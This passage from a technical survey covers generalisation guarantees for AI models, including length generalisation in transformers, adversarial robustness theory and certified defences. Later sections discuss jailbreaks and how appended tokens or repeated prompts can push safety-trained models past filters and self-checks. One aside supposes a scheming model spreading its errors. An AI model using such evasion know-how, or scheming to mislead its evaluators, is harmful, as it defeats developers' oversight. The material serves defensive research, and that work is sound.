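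This is still not a clean test of broad pre-training. Chu and colleagues define "new" conditions relative to their own training mixture, so some could resemble data from the earlier pre-training. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models improved somewhat on speeds outside the mixture's range. Physics models also differ greatly from language models, whose pre-training data are much more varied. The results do show that we can't assume a model will handle unfamiliar conditions just because it is called a foundation model.

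### Whether a model needs tools

If broad pre-training works largely by making inputs familiar, it can't help with facts that didn't exist when training ended. Wang and colleagues argue that such cases require an agent, a system that can act outside the model. By their definition, it must diagnose how an input is unfamiliar, choose among several responses, be able to use an outside resource, and check the result. It might look up a recent event, use a calculator for a long multiplication, or pass a question to a person.

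They describe a "parameter coverage ceiling", meaning that some inputs remain out of reach however a developer adjusts the model's parameters, unless the adjustment adds outside information. The argument is convincing for recent events and private documents. A model with no evidence about yesterday's election result can only guess. More training could add the result, but only after someone had collected it.

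The argument is weaker for exact calculation. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks failed at long symbolic operations, and theoretical limits on networks of fixed depth. But a model that writes out its intermediate steps can do longer calculations than one that must answer immediately. Wang and colleagues count breaking a problem into steps as one of the agent's strategies, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as an agent. They also acknowledge that their argument for the ceiling is not a fully rigorous proof.

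Wang and colleagues prove that giving an agent outside resources can only enlarge the set of inputs that some sequence of actions could handle. They call this result tautological, and it does not show whether the agent will choose the right sequence. They concede that searches can return wrong documents and that errors can build up over several steps. For example, if an agent recognises 90% of the questions that need a search, finds the right document for 95% of those, and reads 98% of the documents correctly, it answers about 84% of such questions this way. They report no experiments of their own and leave generalisation bounds for agents to future research.

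A developer can still run a held-out test on the whole agent, treating the model, its tools and its checks as one system. But daily updates to the document collection, which keep the agent's facts current, also change the system the developer tested.

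## Guarantees for inputs longer than those seen in training

An increase in input length is one of the few changes in data that a developer can define exactly. If a model's training texts had at most 1,000 tokens, any longer text is outside the training range. Making a model larger doesn't necessarily help it handle longer inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones.

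Most of the earlier assumptions about distribution shift don't help when every test input is longer than the training inputs. The training and test distributions share no strings, so the total variation distance between them is 1 and reweighting is impossible. Any bound on the error for longer inputs therefore needs another assumption. Theorists restrict the rule that produces the correct answers, usually to rules that some kind of transformer can compute.

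### Telling two counting rules apart

Suppose a learner is given strings of a's and b's and must find a rule of the form "accept the string if it contains at least k a's", knowing that k is between 1 and 100. The rules for k = 99 and k = 100 both reject every string of up to 98 letters, so strings that short cannot distinguish them. They differ on a string of 99 a's, which only the k = 99 rule accepts. Every other pair of rules differs on a shorter string. A learner that has seen the right answer for every string of up to 99 letters, and picks a rule that fits them all, will therefore be right at every length.

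For this list of rules, 99 is a length generalisation bound. This means a length such that any rule in the class that fits every string up to that length is also right on every longer string. Each pair of different rules has a shortest string on which they disagree, and the smallest bound is the length of the longest of these strings. If the learner's rule were wrong on a long string, it would also disagree with the right rule on some string within the bound, so it would not have fitted the training data. The guarantee has no failure probability δ, because the learner is trained on every string up to the bound instead of a random sample.

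If k could be any whole number, no training length would be enough. Theorists therefore limit the length of the rule's written description, but even a short rule can require long training strings. If k can have up to 20 binary digits, the bound is 1,048,574 letters, and each extra digit roughly doubles it.

### What a transformer can count

To apply this to transformers, theorists need a precise description of the rules that transformers compute. The standard choice, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), is C-RASP (Counting RASP), a small programming language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024.

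At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can check the current letter and count how many positions so far meet a condition. It can add or subtract counts, compare the total with a fixed number, and combine the true-or-false results with "and", "or" and "not". These results can also serve as conditions for further counts, and each level of nesting corresponds to a transformer layer. Transformers can count because an attention head that weights all earlier positions equally computes the share of them that meet a condition.

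For example, a program can check that brackets match and are never nested more than four deep. At every position, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones must be between 0 and 4, and at the end it must be 0. The same program works for strings of any length.

No C-RASP program can compute parity, which means deciding whether the number of a's in a string is even. As a string of only a's gets longer, every count eventually either stops growing or grows by one with each added letter. Every comparison with a fixed number then stays true or stays false, so the program's answer stops changing, while the correct answer changes with every added a.

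Similar-looking tasks can fall on opposite sides of this line. One language consists of strings made from the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and another of strings made from ab and aabb. In the second language, there is one more a than b both after "a" and after "aab", but the next letter can be an a only after "a". Counts can't distinguish these two situations at every length, because only some blocks contain a second a. The first language has a similar ambiguity after "b" and "bba", but every block in it that starts with b contains exactly two b's, so a program can work out where it is by comparing the number of first b's with the number of second b's.

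Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found that transformers' accuracy on these two languages diverges sharply beyond the training length. They also give an algorithm that decides whether C-RASP can express a given regular language (one that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise). They trained small GPT-2-style models on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 letters, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training length on languages in C-RASP, but soon collapsed on the others.

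The contrast is convincing, but the main results show the best that training can achieve. For each language, Yang, Veseli and colleagues chose the model settings that did best on the longest test strings, tried up to 1,000 random starting points, and plotted the best run among those that were perfect on short strings. A developer without long test strings couldn't select a model this way.

### When nobody can calculate the bound

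Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealised learner generalises to longer strings on every task in C-RASP. They did this by showing that a sequence of transformers trained on longer and longer strings converges on one algorithm. The proof does not show how long the training strings must be.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that for C-RASP as a whole, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program. Their argument uses equations whose solutions must be whole numbers:

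1. A C-RASP program can check multiplication. To represent 2 × 3 = 6, a string starts with two x's and then has three blocks, each with one y and two z's. Extra marker letters let the program check that every block has as many z's as there are x's. The string then contains 2 x's, 3 y's and 6 z's.
2. By joining such checks together, one can write a program for any polynomial equation. It accepts some string if the equation has a whole-number solution, and otherwise rejects every string.
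3. Suppose an algorithm could calculate a length generalisation bound. One could then run the program on every string up to that length. If it rejected them all, it would agree with the rule "reject everything" on all short strings, and therefore on all strings, so the equation would have no solution.
4. This would decide whether any such equation has a solution, which Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do.

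The required length therefore grows faster than any computable function of program size. This holds even for transformers with two layers, and also for transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention.

If the transformer rounds inside attention too, it can count only up to some limit. It then computes the same rules as a restricted version of C-RASP that can add counts but not subtract them. This version can't check whether a string of any length has more a's than b's, but it does have a computable bound:

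| Class of rules | Sufficient training length |
|---|---|
| C-RASP with one layer | Polynomial in the largest number in the program |
| C-RASP with two layers and no fixed offsets, such as "at most 4 more a's than b's" | Exponential in the largest number in the program |
| C-RASP with two or more layers | Not computable |
| C-RASP without subtraction | Exponential in the size of the program |
| Transformers that round inside attention | Exponential in a polynomial of precision, width and depth |

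Chen, Ma and Li proved the first two results in 2025. The restriction in the second excludes even the bracket program above. The bounds in the last two results can't be improved to grow more slowly than exponentially. For example, a one-layer transformer with 16-bit precision can implement the rule "at least 65,536 a's", which rejects every shorter string.

### How many strings the learner must see

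A length generalisation bound assumes that the learner sees every string up to a certain length. For the toy rules, this means about 10^30 strings, although the 99 strings consisting of 1 to 99 a's would be enough. Those 99 strings are also easy to describe, since "a, 99 times" is much shorter than the string itself.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a theorem in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*. If two programs without subtraction differ, they differ on some string that has a short description of this kind. The same is true of two one-layer programs. The number of training strings required is therefore at most exponential in program size, whereas the earlier bound was doubly exponential. But the training set must contain the right strings, and a random string of 99 letters has only a 2^(−99) probability of being all a's.

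They use this result to explain an apparent counterexample to the C-RASP theory. If a string may contain at most 50 a's, a program can check parity by comparing the count with each of the 26 even numbers from 0 to 50. The task is therefore in C-RASP, yet trained transformers fail to generalise to longer strings. Transformers do much better at checking whether a string contains more than 50 a's, which requires comparing the count with only one number. For a limit of k, the theorem's sample size is exponential in k for parity but polynomial for this simpler check. This fits the experiments but does not fully explain them, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the number of strings required, and a learner may need fewer.

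### A few long strings or many short ones

Developers usually train on a random sample, so they need a bound that depends on the number and length of the training strings. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves one for transformers that have any number of layers, round every number to a fixed precision and have no information about token positions. It assumes that some transformer of this kind computes the right answers.

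The proof defines a record of everything that affects whether the learned transformer and the correct one can still disagree as they read a string. Each new token either leaves this record unchanged or moves it to a new stage. The record can never return to an earlier stage, because a transformer can't erase what it has stored about earlier tokens. The number of moves is at most some number C, so two transformers that agree on every string of up to C tokens agree on all strings.

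In a random string over an alphabet of s letters, each letter has a probability of at least 1/s of moving the record on, until it reaches a final stage. A string of K letters therefore reaches a final stage with probability at least a(K), the probability of C or more successes in K tries when each succeeds with probability 1/s. For N training strings of up to K letters, with probability at least 1 − δ,

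error on longer random strings ≤ (s/(s − 1)) × B/(N × a(K))

where B grows with the size of the transformers and with ln(1/δ). The left-hand side is an average, so the learned transformer may still be wrong on some long strings.

Suppose there are two letters, C is 10, and 10,000 very long strings would be enough for the error a developer wants. The requirements for shorter strings are:

| Maximum length | a(K) | Strings needed | Total letters, at most |
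|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0 | No guarantee | – |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.2 million | 102 million |
| 12 | 1.9% | 518,000 | 6.2 million |
| 20 | 59% | 17,000 | 340,000 |
| 25 | 89% | 11,300 | 282,000 |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 10,000 | 1 million |

Lengthening the strings from 10 letters to 20 cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Beyond about 25 letters, most strings already reach a final stage, so it is better to use a fixed token budget for more strings than for longer ones. In general, a length of s × C gives an error bound within a factor of two of the best possible for the same token budget. Henry and colleagues also construct tasks and input distributions for which the error must be at least a constant times B/(N × a(K)), so the trade-off is not just the result of a loose proof.

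Nobody can use the formula to choose a training length for a real language model, because C, the smaller of two expressions, is far too large. With 16-bit numbers, 12 layers, 64 dimensions per attention head and a vocabulary of 50,000, the first expression exceeds 10^300. The second would exceed 10^47 even if its unspecified constant were only 1. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that they can predict rates but not realistic numbers.

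The experiments tested the predicted pattern on ordinary 32-bit transformers trained with Adam. In one task, the model had to report whether a string contained all 15 letters of an alphabet. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, while a string of 62 letters does so about 80% of the time. Very short training strings are therefore almost never positive examples. Across this and two other kinds of task, the least resource-intensive training sets that gave at least 75% accuracy at five times the training length usually had fewer, longer strings.

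More complex tasks also required longer strings and more of them, as the theory predicts. The size of the trained model mattered much less than the bounds suggest. Henry and colleagues kept only runs with perfect training accuracy, so some of their results come from a single run out of ten.

### The rule that training finds

A length generalisation bound covers any rule in the class that fits all short strings. Gradient descent trains on only a sample of those strings, and may find a rule that fits the sample but fails on longer inputs. It may also miss a rule that works on longer inputs. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity exactly, but standard training failed to learn it.

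Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, estimate how hard good rules are to find by asking what share of all parameter settings, within fixed limits, gives the right answer on every string of length n. They trained simple one-layer transformers on strings of up to 51 letters and tested them at ten times that length, where guessing would give 50% accuracy:

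| Task | Share of settings that are exactly right | Accuracy on long strings |
|---|---|---|
| Report the first letter | Does not shrink with n | 100% |
| Report whether 1s outnumber 0s | Shrinks as 1/(n ln n) | 82.6% |
| Report the letter at a requested position | Shrinks as 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| The same, with a modified model | Shrinks as 1/n | 85.1% |

When the input is ten times as long, the share of parameter settings that can find the letter at any requested position is about a thousand times smaller. The model's attention has to peak at exactly the right position, and the effect of one kind of small parameter error grows with the square of that position. An error that is harmless at position 50 has 100 times the effect at position 500. The modified model stops this effect from growing, which explains most of the improvement in the formula.

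The share of correct settings imperfectly predicts what training will find. When Zhu and Chiang added position information to the model that compares 1s with 0s, the share shrank much faster, as 1/(n³ ln n), but accuracy on long strings was 87.5%, slightly higher than without it.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues argue that if even a perfect learner needs extremely long strings, the problem should be harder still for gradient descent on limited data. This is a good argument against expecting a guarantee for every rule in the class, but it is weaker as a prediction about ordinary tasks, because the worst cases include rules like "at least 65,536 a's". A learner biased toward simpler rules could get the bracket task right after training only on short strings, although nobody has proved that gradient descent has a strong enough bias of this kind in multi-layer transformers.

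Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite experiments in which some transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters still worked at 150, and others trained on up to 40 still worked at 500. They add that performance inevitably degrades at long enough lengths, so a developer needs to test a model on the longest inputs it will have to handle.

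## Guarantees against inputs chosen by an adversary

A developer who knows the longest input a model will receive can at least test the model at that length. An adversary is harder to plan for because no random sample represents what they will send, so a guarantee has to cover every input they are allowed to choose.

### Robust risk

Write U(x) for the set of inputs into which the adversary may turn x. It could contain every image that differs from x by at most a small amount in each pixel, or every prompt that differs from x in at most five words. The robust risk of a model h is

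R_U(h) = E[ max over z in U(x) of loss(h(z), y) ]

where y is the right answer for x and for all its permitted alterations. If U(x) contains only x, this is the ordinary population risk.

A model with a small ordinary risk can still have a large robust risk. Suppose customers ask the insurer questions of 20 words, and each word has one synonym. Every question then has 2^20, or about 1.05 million, versions. If customers use all of them equally often and the model gets a random one in a million wrong, its ordinary risk is 0.0001%. But about 65% of questions have at least one version that it gets wrong, so its robust risk is about 65%. An ordinary held-out test can't distinguish this model from others with the same ordinary risk, whose robust risk could be as low as 0.0001%, if they get every version of a few questions wrong, or as high as 100%, if chance or a scheming model spreads the errors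 evenly across questions.

The average error, or ordinary risk, bounds the robust risk more tightly when the adversary has few options. If the adversary chooses among K equally common versions of each question, the robust risk is at most K times the ordinary risk. With 1,000 versions, an ordinary risk of 0.0001% would limit the robust risk to 0.1%.

Hoeffding's inequality and the Occam bound also apply to the worst loss over U(x), because it has the same maximum as the ordinary loss. A compressed model's robust risk is therefore at most its robust training loss plus the usual penalty. The robust training loss is hard to compute because it requires finding the most damaging alteration of every training example. Attacks can miss damaging alterations, so testing a model with them gives only a lower limit on its robust risk, whereas a guarantee needs an upper limit. AISI lists a PAC-Bayes or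 compression bound on the remaining probability of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) among the questions on which it knows of no earlier work.

### Why robustness can take more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many extra training examples robustness requires in a simple artificial problem. Each input consists of d measurements. Inputs from one class scatter around a centre θ, and those from the other around −θ. A typical coordinate of θ is about 1 or −1, and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4).

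Suppose each input has 100 million measurements, σ = 50, and the learner has one example, from the first class. It multiplies each measurement of a new input by the corresponding measurement of the example, adds up the products, and chooses the first class if the total is positive. For a new input from that class, the centre contributes about 100 million to the total. Individual noise products are much larger, but their signs are random, so they mostly cancel and leave a standard deviation of about 25 million. The total has the wrong sign only about three times in 100,000.

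Now suppose an adversary who knows the learned weights can change each measurement by up to 0.25, a two-hundredth of the noise. The weights have an average size of about 40, nearly all of it noise from the single example. By moving each measurement in the direction that favours the wrong class, the adversary can change the total by 0.25 × 40 × 100 million, or a billion, which is ten times the signal. The errors in the weights, which cancelled out against random noise, now all add up, and the classifier gets practically every input wrong.

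Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n. With 120 examples, the adversary can change the total by only about 93 million, and the robust error falls to about 0.2%. In general, the number of examples this classifier needs is proportional to ε²√d, where ε is the largest change allowed to each measurement.

No algorithm can avoid most of this need for extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning method has an expected robust error close to one half. The best estimate of θ then has small coordinates, so the adversary can subtract it from every input of the first class and add it to every input of the second. The two classes then look the same to a learner that has seen only those examples. In the case above, their formula gives every method an expected robust error of at least 48% with four examples.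 These results don't determine how well the best method could do with between four and 120 examples.

The adversary in this proof uses only one alteration per class and doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner used. The same limit therefore applies to a distribution shift that happens to alter the inputs in the same way.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose measurements are all 1 or −1. Rounding each measurement to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Linear classifiers, which can't round, still need many more. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of training digits it needed for robustness. Rounding made no significant difference on the colour photographs of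 CIFAR-10. A network trained to resist attacks on those photographs fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but it correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones.

### Getting the extra data without labels

Labels are often the expensive part of a data set, and most of the extra examples don't need them. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove this for the same artificial problem, using self-training:

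1. Train an ordinary classifier on the few labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a larger set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a robust classifier on the newly labelled set.

The first classifier is easy to attack but accurate on unaltered inputs, so most of its labels are right. If 90% are right, multiplying each input by its label and averaging the results gives about 0.8θ plus noise that shrinks as the set grows. The factor of 0.8 doesn't matter, because the resulting classifier uses only the direction of this average. Robustness then requires the same number of labels as ordinary accuracy, and the total number of inputs needed is within a constant factor of what fully labelled training would need.

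For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection. The attacks in these tests could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255:

| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-training with the extra images | 96.4% | 0% |
| Robust training on labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
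| Robust self-training with the extra images | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The model in the first row has a small average error but the worst possible accuracy under attack. The other two figures are upper limits on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower them. Another model, which started from robust pre-training on other images, had a reported accuracy of 57.4%, which fell to 52.9% when attackers restarted their search 1,000 times for each image in part of the test set.

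On photographs of house numbers, 531,000 extra unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and supplying their true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reached the same conclusion, with a method that used unlabelled examples to achieve over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled ones would have given.

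This is encouraging for foundation models, which learn from unlabelled data, but the extra data must be relevant. In the artificial problem, if only a tenth of the unlabelled inputs contain any signal, the learner needs ten times as many relevant inputs as it would if they all did, and so 100 times as many inputs in total. Only a small share of a web-scale collection is relevant to any particular task.

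### General classes of rules

These results concern one artificial distribution. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, study what a learner can guarantee for every distribution and every kind of alteration. In ordinary learning, a learner can learn any class of rules with finite VC dimension by choosing the rule with the fewest training errors. When an adversary can alter the inputs, choosing any single rule from the class can fail, however many examples the learner has.

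Suppose each of the bank's rules accepts every genuine note except for a few slightly creased versions, and no two rules reject the same creased note. This collection has a VC dimension of only 1. A rule that is robust on all the notes the engineers have seen may still reject creased versions of other notes, and an adversary, here a customer who wants to embarrass the bank, can look for them. However, a majority vote among three different rules is always right, because at most one of them rejects any given creased note. The vote isn't one of the bank's rules, and theorists call a learner that may return such a combination improper.

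Montasser and colleagues prove that an improper learner can succeed for every class with a finite VC dimension d. Their bound on the number of examples grows roughly as d × d*/ε, where ε is now the tolerated robust error. The dual VC dimension, d*, measures how many ways individual inputs can divide the rules into those that accept the input and those that reject it. Because d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, the bound can be exponential in d.

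Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removes d* from the number of examples. If some rule in the class is perfectly robust, with probability at least 1 − δ the robust risk after n examples is at most a constant times

(d + ln(1/δ)) / n

The method, bagging, draws many random samples from the training set, chooses a rule with the lowest robust training error on each, and takes a majority vote. Each chosen rule may err on some alteration of an input, but the proof shows that on average no single alteration makes more than a small share of the rules err.

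The dual dimension, d*, now determines the number of training runs. Montasser proves that for some classes, any learner that makes fewer than d* runs can have a robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, even with unlimited data. A class with a VC dimension of 10 could need 2,047 runs. For linear classifiers d* is close to d, but a model with billions of parameters would still need a very large number of runs. Each run must also find a rule with the lowest possible robust training error, which training against attacks only approximates. The theorem shows that data need not be the obstacle to robust learning, but it doesn't provide a method for language models.

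### Why robustness can take a larger model

A model may also have too few parameters to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in a model's output per unit of change in its input. A model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples with d coordinates each must, up to logarithmic factors, have

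L ≥ constant × √(nd/p)

Merely fitting the examples takes about n parameters. Fitting them smoothly, with L no larger than a constant, takes about nd.

The proof uses a union bound, like the bank's. In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all random inputs. If the labels are coin tosses, the probability that a given function fits all n of them is at most about e^(−nd/L²). For one of N functions to fit, ln N must therefore be at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters behaves like a list of N functions with ln N roughly equal to p, so p must also be at least about nd/L².

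The law requires three assumptions:

- Small changes in the parameters make small changes in the function, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of a random input stays close to its average. This holds for bell curves and for points spread evenly over a sphere, and the law also allows mixtures of such distributions.
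- The labels contain noise, and the model's training error is below the noise level. Without noise, a small and smooth rule might fit everything.

In what they call speculation, Bubeck and Sellke apply the law to 60,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. Counting every pixel as a dimension gives an estimate of 47 million parameters for a robust fit. But the images vary in far fewer ways than that, and with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the estimate falls to roughly 1 to 10 million. In an earlier experiment, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The 3 million figure is within the estimated range and well above the 60,000 parameters needed just to fit the data, but a tenfold range is easy to match. For ImageNet, they suggest that robust models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained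 networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

The proved constants are much weaker than these estimates. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with every constant explicit, though not optimised. If we treat the digits as 784-dimensional data that satisfy its assumptions, this version rules out a Lipschitz constant below 1 only for models with up to about 45 parameters. We can therefore use the law as a guide to how the required model size grows, but not to certify that a particular model is too small.

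A large model isn't necessarily robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model stayed vulnerable at every size, while another became robust at about nd parameters. The law doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the error falls below the noise level. It does apply to a small model trained to imitate a large robust one.

### What the size law implies for text

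Most pre-training does not meet the law's condition about noise. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (2024) extends the law to cross-entropy, where the noise level is the loss that even a perfect model would have. A language model that sees each token once has a training loss above that level, so the law places no limit on it. The law applies only to models that have actually fitted their data closely enough. Models trained on 20 tokens per parameter have not, even if current language models have the capacity to reach nearly zero training loss, as *The Price of Robustness* (2026) claims. The law is more likely to apply to fine-tuning that makes many passes over a small data set.

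Isoperimetry is also hard to establish for text, because it isn't even clear how to measure the distance between two prompts. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption but proves a weaker law. According to Peter, one of its bounds is proportional to √(n/p) for n examples and p parameters, so about n parameters could be enough for a smooth fit. Another grows as n^(1/d), where d is the dimension of the data, and is only 1.04 for a trillion examples in 768 dimensions.

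Peter extends the law to inputs that depend on one another in a chain, which seems closer to text. However, his theorem requires the labels to remain random once all the inputs are known. In next-token prediction, the label at one position is part of the input at the next, so knowing all the inputs reveals nearly all the labels.

Self-attention, the central operation in a transformer, does not in general have a finite Lipschitz constant. *The Price of Robustness* avoids this problem for classifiers by measuring the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. It again finds that a model needs about nd parameters to fit its data and keep this distance large.

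### Certifying an image classifier with random noise

The results on data and model size describe what robustness requires in general, but a developer with a finished model needs a certificate, which proves that no permitted alteration of a given input can change the answer. Randomised smoothing produces a certificate without using the network's internals. The developer replaces the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which runs f on many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the class that f outputs most often.

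Suppose f chooses class A for a share p of the noisy copies of an input, with p above one half. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, then g chooses A for every input within a distance of

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a normal distribution lies below that point. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

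This is because, when class A has a given share p of the noisy copies, moving the input a given distance reduces that share most if the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. That boundary must be exactly σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original input, so a shorter move leaves more than half of the noisy copies on A's side. With any other classifier that has the same p, class A keeps at least as large a share after the same move. Carmon and colleagues credit Cohen and colleagues with the proof that this kind of smoothing certifies robustness.

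The developer has to estimate p because nobody can compute it exactly. In Carmon and colleagues' procedure, the classifier first labels 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common label. It then labels 10,000 fresh copies to calculate a lower limit on p, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being above the true value. If the limit is not above one half, the smoothed classifier gives no answer.

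The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the developer can conclude only that p is at least 99.93%. With the σ of 0.25 that Carmon and colleagues used, the radius is then 0.80. Doubling the radius with the same noise would take about 90 billion copies. Using more noise takes less computation but makes the images harder to classify, so the developer usually has to train the classifier on noisy images. Carmon and colleagues found that unlabelled data helped here too, raising certified accuracy by about five percentage points.

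A radius of 0.64 is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, and this radius allows one value to change by 0.64, or all of them to change by about 3 steps out of 255 each. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so the answer may still be wrong.

A developer can use certificates and a held-out test to bound the robust risk. An image counts as a success only if the smoothed classifier classifies it correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.64. If 600 of 1,000 fresh images succeed, the robust error for changes within that radius is at most 40% + 3.9% + 0.1%, or 44%, with 95% confidence. The 3.9 points are Hoeffding's margin, and the 0.1 covers certificates that are wrong by chance. The bound covers any attack within that radius, including one invented later, on images from the same source.

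### Certificates for text

A developer can't add noise to a word as they can to a pixel, but they could add it to the vectors that represent words inside the model. However, replacing one word with another may move the vector farther than any radius the method can certify.

Hiding words at random works better. The classifier sees many copies of a text, each of which keeps every word with probability q and masks the rest, and the majority decides. Suppose the adversary replaces r words. The original and altered texts look identical in any copy that masks all r of them, which happens with probability (1 − q)^r. The winning class's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − (1 − q)^r, and the answer is safe if

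p − (1 − (1 − q)^r) > 1/2

When 90% of the copies agree, the certificate covers any four replacements if each copy keeps 10% of the words, but none if each copy keeps half, because a single replacement could then change half the votes.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. To certify 20 replacements in a text of 200 words, even with 99% agreement, each copy may keep only about 3.3% of the words, or about seven. Seven random words may be enough to recognise the topic of an article, but not to answer a question about an insurance policy. The method also requires more computation, since using 10,000 copies means running the model 10,000 times for each input.

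Free-form answers are harder to certify because two good answers rarely match word for word, so there is no majority. It is easier to certify a yes-or-no decision about the prompt, such as whether a safety filter should block it. In erase-and-check, the filter examines the whole prompt and every version with up to a set number of tokens removed from the end, and it blocks the prompt if it finds any version harmful. Suppose the limit is 20 and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. One of the 21 versions is then the original request, so the filter blocks the altered prompt whenever it would have blocked the original, whatever the added tokens are.

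A held-out test can again turn this into a guarantee. If the filter catches 950 of 1,000 fresh harmful requests, it catches at least 91.1% of requests from the same source with 95% confidence, even after an attacker has added 20 tokens. However, the filter must run 21 times per prompt instead of once, and it raises more false alarms. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless texts could block up to 21% of harmless prompts, because any one of the 21 versions can trigger it.

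The computation required rises steeply if the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, because a prompt that is 120 tokens long after the insertions has more than 10^22 versions with up to 20 tokens removed. No certificate of this kind covers an attacker who rephrases the request, which is the easiest attack for a person to make. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (2024) proposes a replacement for the Lipschitz condition that is meant to apply to text as well as images. Any such certificate still requires a definition of which inputs count as close, and nobody has one for harmful requests that covers everything an attacker might write.

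### Limits for models that follow prompts

Some researchers argue that no amount of training is enough against an attacker who can write any prompt. Wolf and colleagues (2023) and Su and colleagues (2024) argued that if training leaves any chance of a behaviour, some prompt can make that behaviour more likely.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's text is a mixture of two sources, a well-behaved one with nearly all the weight and a badly behaved one with a weight of one in a million. The model predicts the next words by judging which source the text so far came from. The attacker writes sentences that are ten times as likely to come from the bad source. Each one multiplies the odds by ten:

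odds of the bad source after k sentences = (1/1,000,000) × 10^k

The bad source has a probability of 50% after six sentences and 99% after eight. Even if more safety training made the initial weight a million times smaller, at one in a trillion, the attacker would need only 12 sentences to reach 50%.

The premise of a non-zero probability is almost always true, because language models convert scores into probabilities with a function that never returns zero. Every possible answer therefore has a non-zero probability unless something outside the model blocks it.

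The rest of the argument is less certain. A real model needn't behave like a mixture of two sources, and training could teach it to give the user's text little weight as evidence about how it should behave. Limiting the prompt's length also helps. The attacker in the example could raise the probability to only 0.1% with three sentences, although he could then try the prompt thousands of times. A proof that a prompt exists also doesn't show that anyone can find it. In practice, however, attackers have kept finding prompts that lead safety-trained models to give answers their developers tried to prevent.

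These arguments are compatible with the certificates, which apply only when the attacker's options are restricted. But they mean that a developer can't promise robustness to every possible prompt just because a behaviour has become very rare on ordinary prompts.

### More parameters and more computation

Bubeck and Sellke noted in 2021 that larger networks had consistently been more robust in experiments on images, and that size improved robustness more than ordinary accuracy. Those networks had usually been trained against attacks. The size law could explain the trend in models that fit noisy data closely, but it doesn't imply that a larger language model will resist more jailbreaks, because pre-training doesn't meet its conditions.

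A developer can also use more computation on each answer, for example by having the model check its own output. If one check misses 10% of harmful answers and checks make their mistakes independently, five checks would all miss only 0.001%. But an attacker looks for a prompt whose answer the checker misjudges, and such an answer may pass every time, so in the worst case five checks are no better than one. Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee from repeated runs because the developer adds fresh random noise that the attacker can't predict, and because the certificate covers only limited changes to the input. Self-checking has no comparable proof. AISI asks whether self-checking provably enlarges the set of inputs on which a model is safe, compared with ordinary training against attacks, and again knows of no earlier work on the question.

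## Using a guarantee in a safety argument

A developer who wants approval for a model has to show that it is safe enough for a particular use, which usually takes more than one guarantee. The developer combines these guarantees in a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Anthropic has adopted this definition. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

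### A worked budget

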